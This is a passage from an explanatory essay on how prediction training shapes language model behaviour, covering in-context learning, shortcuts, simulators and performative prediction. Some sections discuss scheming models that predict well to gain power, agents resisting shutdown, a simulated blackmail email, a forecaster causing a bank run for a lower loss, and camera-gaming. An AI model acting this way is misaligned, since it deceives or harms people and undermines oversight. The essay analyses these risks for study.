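The formula fit the results very well when Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on linear regression, a classification task and drawing balls from urns, which is like the coin example with more outcomes. With only three fitted constants per setting, it predicted the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression, and about as well for the urns. It also accounts for transient generalization, in which networks trained on a moderate number of tasks first learned the general method and later lost it in favour of memorising. This happens because memorising always gives a lower training loss in these experiments,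 and with enough training that advantage outweighs its complexity. Grokking goes in the opposite direction because the general rule fits the training data perfectly, so memorising has no lasting advantage.

Wider networks remembered more, and the fitted penalty on complexity was smaller for them, so scale may not always favour simple rules. The team also disputes the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, with many tasks, more training only brings networks closer to the general method. In the urn experiments, networks kept drifting slowly towards remembering.

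The theory has been less thoroughly tested where more than two methods compete. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes four methods in networks trained on sequences where each symbol depends on the previous one. The networks either recalled training sources or estimated a new one, using either single symbols or pairs. They moved between these methods in distinct stages during training. The formula also assumes a simple relation between a program's length and how hard it is for a transformer to learn, which Wurgaft and colleagues consider a crucial limitation. Nobody can yet list the "tasks" in internet text, so we cannot use these results to predict when a large language model will recall and when it will generalize.

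Elmoznino and colleagues think the findings of Raventós and colleagues favor compression over the Bayesian account, which can explain almost any result by assuming suitable prior expectations. But their own suggestion, that the network may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks, was also made after the result was known. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two accounts. In their view, the general method is Bayesian once you include a prior preference for simple methods. Their version makes numerical predictions that could have turned out to be wrong.

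### Do large language models pass Bayesian tests?

The Bayesian account has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing a model's training data. If the order of the examples carries no information, as with coin flips, a Bayesian predictor cannot learn anything from examples it generates itself. In the two-coin example, the predicted probability of heads after one head is 82%. If the predictor then generates another flip, it gets heads with probability 82%, which raises the prediction to 89%, or tails with probability 18%, which returns it to 50%. The average of the new predictions, 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50, is again 82%. The predictions therefore form a martingale, like the fair game described earlier.

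*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data. The models passed on short continuations, but their predictions drifted in longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They illustrate the danger with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the predictions drift, the invented results can change the drug's apparent effect even though they add no new information.

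Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible loss, which no real model reaches. They are right, but this makes the theory hard to test on large models unless someone can also predict how far short real models should fall. They call for practical bounds on this shortfall.

The test also assumes that the model treats the examples as independent draws, but in much of the text on the internet, items depend on what came before them. For example, people who make up a list of coin flips tend to avoid long runs, so an ideal predictor of human-written lists would take the order into account and could fail the test. Failing therefore shows that a model is unreliable for filling in trial data, but doesn't rule out a Bayesian mixture over other kinds of source. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training, which the argument from minimum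 prediction loss does not cover.

### Gradient descent inside the network

Bayesian theory describes what a network should predict, but not how it calculates the prediction. One possible method is gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the input-output pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. A learner might assume that the output is w times the input, start with w = 0, and repeatedly adjust w to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the prediction for 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6.

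A transformer layer can do the first step in one operation. It multiplies each example's output by the similarity between that example's input and the new input, measured here by their product, and adds up the results: 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The attention mechanism in a transformer computes weighted sums of this kind. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simplified transformer with k layers and suitable weights can carry out k such steps. According to Elmoznino and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues proved that training finds weights of this kind under certain assumptions about the data. Genewein and colleagues add that later work found more sophisticated versions in trained networks. They see no conflict between gradient descent and the Bayesian account, because gradient descent can be a good way to approximate Bayesian predictions. This evidence comes mainly from small networks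 and regression problems, so it shows what transformers can learn, but not how a large language model handles an ordinary prompt.

A network that works in this way contains an optimization process, which optimizes the fit to numbers already in the prompt. Goal-directed behaviour requires choosing outputs for their expected consequences, and least-squares regression does not do this. Suppose that the numbers are share prices and that publishing the forecast would move the market. An agent that wanted the price to rise would choose its forecast for the effect on traders. The regression would still return the value that best continues the pattern, because nothing in the calculation depends on what happens after the output. These experiments do not test whether training could produce a learned optimizer with an objective of its own.

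The distinction is less clear when the predicted text records someone pursuing a goal. Genewein and colleagues describe Algorithm Distillation, in which Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the actions in the learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents. Those agents earned more reward with experience, so predicting their actions well required predicting their improvement. After training, the transformer improved its own actions in the same way while its weights stayed fixed. A network trained only to predict can therefore behave like a reward-seeking learner if its training data show such learners and its outputs are used as actions.

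Prediction can still lead to bad choices when a model acts, because the model treats its own actions as evidence. For example, a doctor might give a drug only to patients who pass a blood test, but leave the test out of the medical records. Patients who get the drug usually recover, because the test identifies those the drug can help. A model trained on the records may write "give the drug" and then predict recovery, as though its own output showed that the patient had passed the test. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. They argue that reliable agency requires training in which the model acts and observes the results, which a fixed collection of text cannot provide.

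## Why compression does not settle behaviour on unfamiliar data

The Occam bound limits a short rule's error on new cases from the same source, but not on cases from elsewhere. For example, the rule "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4" is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. The full calendar rule is also correct for those years, but it excludes century years that are not divisible by 400, such as 2100. In Python, the simple rule takes 6 characters and the full rule takes 33. A learner that chose the shortest rule that fits the years from 1901 to 2099 would get 2100 wrong. The simple rule is a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training data but fails when circumstances change.

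A preference for short rules excludes some bad ones. Suppose someone adds a 100-bit instruction to a spam filter to reverse all its answers from 2031 onwards. With 100,000 samples, the limit on the error rises only from 0.70% for the earlier 1,000-bit rule to 0.77% with the added instruction. But the filter will get nearly every email wrong from 2031. A learner that chose the shortest rule would leave out the added instruction, but the same preference led to the wrong rule for leap years.

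Which rule is shorter depends on the description language, as with Kolmogorov complexity. For a neural network, the closest equivalent to a description language is its architecture and training method, because these determine which functions it can learn from few examples. Fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity, since a narrow set of harmful examples fits both a narrow rule and a broad one. This may help explain emergent misalignment.

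### How more data changes the preferred rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out which rule a learner should prefer if it minimizes the total description length. With N training examples, it chooses the rule p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example compared with the true probabilities. The learner pays L(p) once but pays D(p) for every example, so accuracy becomes more important as the data set grows.

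Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs, and there are three possible rules. The background rule checks for water behind the bird. It takes 100 bits and has an excess of 0.30 bits per photograph. The shape rule looks at the bird itself, and takes 1,000 bits with an excess of 0.05. The location rule also recognises where each photograph was taken and knows which birds live there. It takes 11,000 bits and has no excess. The total lengths in bits are then:

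| Photographs | Background rule | Shape rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 11,000 |

The shape rule takes 900 bits more than the background rule but saves 0.25 bits per photograph, so it becomes the shorter choice beyond 3,600 photographs. The location rule takes another 10,000 bits and saves a further 0.05 bits per photograph, so it becomes the shortest beyond 200,000. The learner selects the shape rule, the one most likely to work in a new place, only between these two sizes. More data therefore improves robustness at first and later reduces it.

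The kind of data matters as well as the amount. If the collection included more ducks on land, the excess of the background rule might rise to 0.50, and the learner would switch to shape at 2,000 photographs instead of 3,600. In other cases, no amount of data may favour the robust rule. If the shape rule took 10,000 bits, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would go straight from background to location at about 36,000 photographs. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining on varied data helps because the network has already learned much of what a complex rule needs, so adding the rule takes fewer bits.

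### A test with coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer. Its colour was easier to learn but matched the right answer in only 75% of images. The theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when they have few training examples and on shape when they have more.

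In another version, the researchers reversed 15% of the labels at random, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour had opposite meanings in two equally large groups of images, so it was useless on its own. But each image also had a pattern of pixels along one edge, drawn from 50 patterns for its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group, interpret the colour and get every label right. This rule is like the location rule, and the theory predicts that it will replace the shape rule once there is enough data.

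Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule by training networks on images in which only one feature was informative and calculating prequential code lengths from how quickly the loss fell. They then trained networks on the ordinary images and measured how much accuracy dropped when they shuffled one feature among the test images. The networks switched features at close to the predicted data set sizes. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Adding more edge patterns delayed the switch away from shape, as expected if the patterns make the rule longer. The switches were more gradual than in the theory, because the networks used a mixture of features near the crossover.

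This is good evidence that the tradeoff between length and accuracy governs which features these networks use. But the estimated length of each rule comes from how quickly the same kind of network learns it, so "simple" means "easy for this network to learn". The networks also had only two hidden layers, and the researchers knew in advance which features were available. Making the same prediction for a language model would require a list of the rules it might learn from its training text, and nobody has one.

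### When more context makes a shortcut available

Yang, Li and colleagues, who also prove the Occam bound described earlier, studied how shortcuts arise in step-by-step reasoning. Their models evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A chain-of-thought model writes all these steps in one text and uses the whole text so far to predict each new token. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back, so when it squares 4, its input does not include the rest of the calculation.

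Reading the full text is only a small disadvantage on familiar data. Yang and colleagues proved that a chain-of-thought transformer can find the part of the text that belongs to the current subproblem and apply the recursive model's rule to it. This requires a fixed number of extra layers and increases the number of weights by at most a constant factor, so the Occam bound on error also increases by roughly a constant factor. In their experiments, the recursive model learned the task from fewer examples, but with enough data both models were almost perfect.

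However, the full text also contains clues irrelevant to the current subproblem. If the final answer in every training example happens to equal a number from an earlier step, copying that number fits the data and is a shorter rule than doing the calculation. A learner with a simplicity bias will learn to copy, even though it could represent the correct rule.

Yang and colleagues proved that this kind of shortcut must fail somewhere. Suppose a rule that uses the full text fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. Then, for at least one subproblem the model saw in training, the rule gives a different answer when the surrounding text is removed. If its answers never changed, it would still fit the data when given only the subproblems. It would then have to be shorter than itself, which is a contradiction.

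The two models differed greatly on longer calculations. Both were six-layer transformers trained on calculations of up to 595 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers by length.

| Length, relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
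| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought model soon did no better than guessing among the ten possible last digits. These results alone do not show that shortcuts were responsible, since a transformer may also handle unfamiliar positions in a text badly for other reasons. Yang and colleagues therefore planted clues that matched the answer in training but not in testing. When the clue was a number from a deeply nested step, the chain-of-thought model gave that number 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. Across six kinds of clue, the chain-of-thought model followed the clue in about 70% to 99% of its answers.

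The recursive model did better because its designers knew which text was irrelevant and hid it. Irrelevant text is easy to identify in arithmetic but much harder to identify in a detective story, where the important clue may be in the first chapter. Hiding the surrounding text also doesn't help with unfamiliar subproblems. The recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. The experiments show that small transformers take available shortcuts, but not how often ordinary text allows them.

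### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly without learning the rule that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The simulations used Newton's laws, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

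The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the strength of this force, and used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law for every sample.

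Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why compression does not settle how a model behaves on unfamiliar data. Researchers trained models on lists of moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. To predict a legal next move, a model needs to distinguish two boards only if they allow different moves, so pretraining does little to make it learn other differences between boards.

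The fine-tuning test shows what a model can readily reuse, not everything it contains. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with a separate token for each, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

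With these changes, the rule that the network learned depended on how many past positions it received. A transformer that received 100 positions represented the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, similar to Kepler's description of orbits, while one that received only two represented the force, as Newton did. The orbits were the same in both cases, so the architecture determined which description the network learned.

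The transformer that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing the better predictor would therefore have chosen the model without a precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that only a model based on forces could handle radically unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, since a planet pulled by two suns does not generally follow an ellipse.

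### Consistency across versions of a question

Small changes to a question can also make the strongest current models fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they got all 16 answers right (four versions, four tries each) for only 85.8% of the groups.

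Some drop is inevitable, because a model that was right 98% of the time and made mistakes independently would get 16 answers in a row right only 72% of the time. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. A model that lacked an ability should fail all four questions in a group, but when the 12 best models made mistakes in a group, they were usually on only one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three. These models could solve the problem, but not reliably when its details changed.

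It is less clear that shortcuts caused the failures. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly overlap. The errors most like shortcuts, in which a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, made up 8%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the results do not measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. Individual people also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

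### Learned structure that transfers

Predictive training can still teach a model things that help elsewhere. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much reusable structure a data set contains. The measure uses the program that gives the shortest two-part code for the data, among all programs that run within a time limit. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected code length of the data under it is the time-bounded entropy. Random bytes have almost no epiplexity, because no program helps predict them. A long run of alternating zeros and ones also has very little, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Data with high epiplexity have a lot of structure that a model can learn with the available computing time.

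In practice, one can estimate epiplexity from the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is the regret of the prequential code. The Occam bound penalises extra bits in a model, whereas with epiplexity they may be an advantage. The two are compatible because they are used for different comparisons. The bound is used to compare rules that fit the same data, and it favours the shorter one. Epiplexity is used to compare data sets, and a model that has learned more structure from one of them has more to reuse on another task.

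Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final board followed, so the model could work out the board by applying the moves. In the other, the board came first, and the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The board-first format had higher epiplexity and was harder to predict, so the model trained on it compressed its data less well. The board-first model still transferred better. After fine-tuning, both models were equally good at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side was.

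Finzi and colleagues also found that ordinary web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small photographs, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. This could help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, though it may also do so because text describes many of the tasks that people want models to do. They stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular new task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it.

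Another of their experiments shows that a predictor may need abilities that the source of its data lacks. A simple program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model received the table with some columns missing, followed by the sequence. It learned to use the probabilities it was given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The program never estimated any probabilities. Likewise, the author of the detective story in Sutskever's example can choose the culprit without having to deduce who it is.

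### Proofs that were not in the training text

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training text. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the approximate solutions a standard method gives. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people still understood almost none of the new proofs.

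*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases, and that most of the others were general proofs. But counterexamples can also require new ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and Quanta Magazine (2026) called the work innovative because it used ideas from a distant field. In November, Anthropic models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) announced this in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a title that ironically uses a dismissive term for language models from 2021.

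These proofs refute the claim that a language model can only recombine its training text, if the claim is meant to limit what a model can discover. The proofs do combine known symbols and methods of reasoning, but so do proofs by human mathematicians, so in this weaker sense the claim does not rule out any discovery.

The proofs are compatible with the failures on elementary questions because a proof has to be found only once, and a checker can reject the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to obtain its 372 results. An assistant that reads charts has to be right every time, and often nobody checks its answer.

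The proofs also don't show that compression produced this ability. Post-training contributed to them, and it rewards a model for solving problems rather than for predicting existing text. The models also had time to reason, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result in OpenAI's October release. One could measure how much came from prediction alone by giving the base models, before post-training, the same problems and computing time, and comparing how many they prove with how many the post-trained models prove.

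## How a text predictor produces goal-directed behaviour

People wrote most of the text that language models train on, and they usually wrote it to achieve something, such as selling a car or winning an argument. A predictor that can infer a writer's goal needs fewer bits to encode what the writer writes next. Training for prediction therefore rewards a network for representing writers' goals, whether or not the network has any of its own.

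### Aims make behaviour easier to predict

Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, one of which captures a piece without losing anything in return. A predictor based only on the rules needs log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits to encode any of them. If it instead gives the capture a probability of 90%, because players usually try to win, it needs only 0.15 bits when the player takes the piece.

Some players have other aims. Suppose one player in ten is a parent who is letting a child win and takes a free piece only 5% of the time. At first, the best prediction for a capture is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 82%. If the player passes up a free piece, the probability that the player is such a parent rises from 10% to 51%. After a second missed capture it rises to 91%, and the probability that the player will take a third free piece is only 13%. If the player leaves that one too, the predictor needs 0.2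 bits to encode the missed capture, compared with 3.3 bits for a predictor that assumes everyone plays to win. The data doesn't label the player's aim, so the predictor infers it from the moves, as the Bayesian predictor inferred which of two coins was in use.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) extends this argument to text in general. A writer's beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be produce an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the text. A language model receives only the text, but it can predict better if it represents the beliefs and desires behind it.

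Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with nothing to identify who wrote them. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a linear classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. The state also affected what the network generated. When he set its starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of its output matched that kind.

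He found similar evidence in earlier work on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron's activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues tested larger models on questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included information about the test questions, so the models' answers depended partly on what sort of author the prompt suggested.

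Andreas acknowledges that these experiments cover only simple aspects of an author's mind. The tone of a review, for example, is much simpler than a plan. He also points out that planning programs search through many possibilities, while a network has a fixed number of layers for each token. That limit mattered more in 2022 than it does now, because current models can write out thousands of intermediate steps.

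### Simulators and characters

The encyclopedia network could write as any of the three kinds of author, but it had no consistent beliefs of its own. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, generalizes this distinction by calling the network a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which apply equally to rocks and to people with opposing goals but have no goals themselves. The same model may write a plan for crossing the border when prompted about a smuggler, and a plan for catching the smuggler when prompted about a customs officer.

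The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of competence up to the limit of its own abilities. For example, if villains in stories usually overlook something, a good predictor will write a villain who does too. The essay also argues that no single goal would compress the training text well, because the people who wrote it had incompatible goals, often pursued them poorly, and included many details that serve no goal, such as the year in a timestamp.

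Conjecture sees no need to assume further that the model is an actor whose own goal is to play every part accurately. An agent that valued accurate prediction should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down, and pretraining rewards none of these.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the characters a language model simulates to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object and sticks to it. A model with no hidden record of a choice only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If asked to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it might name a different object each time, all consistent with the answers so far. Similarly, the start of a conversation fits many characters, and each reply narrows them down. Post-training makes one persona, the assistant, much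 more likely than the others.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that when a simple chatbot professes a desire for self-preservation, this is "mere" role play, because the system has no needs. The paper allows that a longer lifetime and persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a character and being one. This distinction matters for whether a system has desires, but less for what it does. If a model simulates a blackmailer and a program sends the resulting email, the victim receives the same threat whether or not the model is only playing a role.

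The simulator account is also a hypothesis about how the network works inside, and low loss does not prove it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several other mechanisms that could predict text well in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to minimize its loss, and an agent that predicts well only to gain power later (scheming). They think a predictive model of the world is a plausible description of language models, but are less sure it still fits after reinforcement learning.

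### Predicting a writer can take more skill than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives several reasons why human ability isn't an upper limit for models trained to predict human text. Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that has seen only 8633 has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper have already run the experiment, but a model has to forecast the outcome from the description of the methods.

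A person needs no special skill to misspell a word, but predicting which word they will misspell requires knowledge of their habits. Yudkowsky compares a model that makes such predictions to an actress who plays a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Commenters on the essay objected that being human is not a task with a maximum score, since people can also improve at almost everything they do. This objection does not refute the narrower claim that the prediction loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, though a model may not achieve that improvement. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor the products of large primes, and the earlier result on one-way functions suggests that some text will remain hard for every efficient predictor. But where the patterns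 are learnable, a model could become better at anticipating people's aims and reactions than the people who wrote its training text.

### What training on fixed text rewards

Training adjusts only the model's probabilities, because the text it trains on is fixed. If a news report says that a struggling bank "survived" and the model gives "collapsed" a high probability, its loss goes up, but the prediction doesn't affect the bank or the report. A network therefore can't reduce its loss by making the world, or even the rest of the document, easier to predict.

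This shows that pretraining doesn't reward steering the world, but a pretrained model might still do it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pretraining also gives a model no incentive to ignore its influence, because its predictions couldn't have affected anything described in the training data. How the model behaves once people act on its predictions therefore depends on how it generalizes. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people, who plan years ahead, may require mechanisms for long-term planning, which later training could turn to other uses.

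The incentives change when a system is scored on predictions that affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. A high figure frightens readers into withdrawing their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

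f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three announcements come true exactly: 10%, 60% and 90%. These are the honest forecasts, or fixed points. The table adds a fourth announcement and gives the expected cross-entropy loss for all four.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

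Announcing 97% has the lowest expected loss. A system that chose its forecast to minimize this loss would cause a bank run 94% of the time, although it could have announced 10% and been exactly right. Its forecast would also be slightly dishonest, since the actual probability would be 94%. The system would choose 97% because nearly certain events take fewer bits to encode, which requires no hostility towards the bank.

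Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how people react to a forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is completely certain. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as desired, but no scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

Ordinary gradient descent does not have this problem, because it treats the outcomes as given. If the AI first announces 50%, the actual probability is 47.6%, so training lowers the next forecast, and this repeats until the forecast settles at 10%. From a start of 70%, it rises to 90% instead. In both cases the final forecast matches the actual probability, and training has not selected it for its low loss. But the incentive to steer can return if the learning method estimates the eventual score of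 each possible announcement, as Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, does, or if developers try many training methods and keep the one whose forecasts score best over time.

Training a model on its own outputs can have a similar effect. Suppose a model writes a page and training then rewards it for how predictable the whole page was. The model could get an almost perfect score by repeating one word. If developers instead add the page to a fixed training set, the loss again treats every token as given, so the model gets no reward for having made the page easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even without that reward, a more agentic model could choose its early outputs to make later ones easier to predict whenever people feed its outputs back in. Reinforcement learning goes further because it rewards outputs for their results.

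One possible remedy is to ask the model to predict only what would happen if nobody read its forecast. To make such cases real, people could commit to discarding some randomly chosen forecasts unread. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach. If other AI systems can guess what a discarded forecast would have been, and people act on those guesses, the forecast can still influence the outcome.

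### From predictions to actions

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Another program carries out actions described in the text, such as running a command or sending an email, and adds the results to the text. When the model predicts that a good travel agent would book a particular flight, this second program books it. If the predicted travel agent chooses flights for their expected consequences, the whole system shows goal-directed behaviour, even if the network was trained only to predict.

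A second method is to make success part of the prompt. A model trained on chess games labelled with their results can start from the label "White wins" and predict White's moves. This favours moves that often come before a win. Conjecture cites the Decision Transformer, which used this approach and, in some experiments, learned how to earn reward by training on recordings of random behaviour. Some random attempts go well by chance, and the label makes the model more likely to continue those. The resulting behaviour can therefore be more effective than that of any agent in the data.

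A third method is to predict the consequences of each available action and choose the best. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the formal ideal of this method. At each step, it chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ P(e | history, a) × (r(e) + V(history, a, e)).

The sum runs over everything e that the agent might perceive next. The reward contained in e is r(e), and V is the expected total of later rewards, up to some time limit, if the agent keeps choosing in the same way. The probabilities P come from a version of Solomonoff's predictor whose programs take the agent's actions as inputs. The agent's actions therefore don't count as evidence about hidden facts, unlike in the case of the model that prescribed a drug and then inferred that the patient must have passed the test.

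Suppose AIXI has one choice left, between two doors. Its predictor assigns a 30% chance to a reward of 10 behind the left door and a 90% chance to a reward of 2 behind the right. The expected rewards are 3 and 1.8, so it goes left. If it minimized expected reward instead, it would go right. The predictor is the same in both cases, so it needs the same number of bits to encode any history. That code length measures the agent's knowledge but carries no information about its goal.

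AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it, but it shows that a compressor without goals can be part of an agent that has them. Its predictions about the world all come from an ideal compressor, and the rest of the system is a short rule for choosing actions.

Choosing actions this way can go wrong even when every prediction is correct. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a system that predicts what cameras will show and picks the action expected to result in the largest number of happy people. It may pick an action that only makes people look happy on camera. The prediction would still be right about the camera images, which are all the system was trained to predict.

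### What a low loss rules out

Low loss puts some limit on how often a model behaves in ways that never occur in its training source. Let D be the true distribution of documents, and suppose that encoding a document from D takes an average of d more bits with the model's probabilities than with the true ones. Let q be the probability that a document written by the model contains some behaviour that never occurs under D, such as a recipe that ends in a threat to the reader.

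The model has a total probability of only 1 − q left for all the documents that do occur. At best, it divides this in the right proportions, so that each document gets 1 − q times its true probability. This adds log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits to every document, and any other division adds more on average. The excess d must be at least this large, so

q ≤ 1 − 2^(−d).

If the behaviour never occurs in D, it can appear in at most 6.7% of the model's documents when the excess is 0.1 bits. The limit is 50% for an excess of 1 bit and 99.9% for 10 bits. The limit is slightly higher if the behaviour is very rare in D. For example, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of real documents can appear in up to about 7.2% of the model's documents when the excess is 0.1 bits.

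An excess of ten bits is only a third of one percent of the code length of a 1,000-token document at 3 bits per token. A model that threatened the reader in 99.9% of its documents and otherwise wrote perfectly would have this excess. Its loss would look excellent, but anyone who read a few of its documents would notice the threats. Developers also can't calculate d for a real model, because nobody knows the true probabilities of human text.

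The limit is much weaker after a rare prompt, because rare prompts hardly affect the average. If a document begins with the prompt x with probability D(x), the excess after x can be as high as d/D(x). If d is 0.1 bits, the excess after a prompt that begins half of all documents is at most 0.2 bits, and the limit on unseen behaviour is 13%. After a prompt that begins one document in 100, the excess can reach 10 bits, and the limit is 99.9%. Most long prompts are far rarer than that. At 3 bits per token, a typical sequence of 50 tokens has a probability of about 2^(−150).

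A model can't behave this badly after every prompt. If d is 0.1 bits, at most 1% of documents can begin with an opening after which the excess is 10 bits or more. This limit is reassuring when prompts resemble the training data, but people choose their own prompts, and an agent's prompt may contain tool instructions and results unlike most documents on the web. Using the same weights for different prompts may also keep a network well behaved in rare cases, but the loss does not guarantee it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs.

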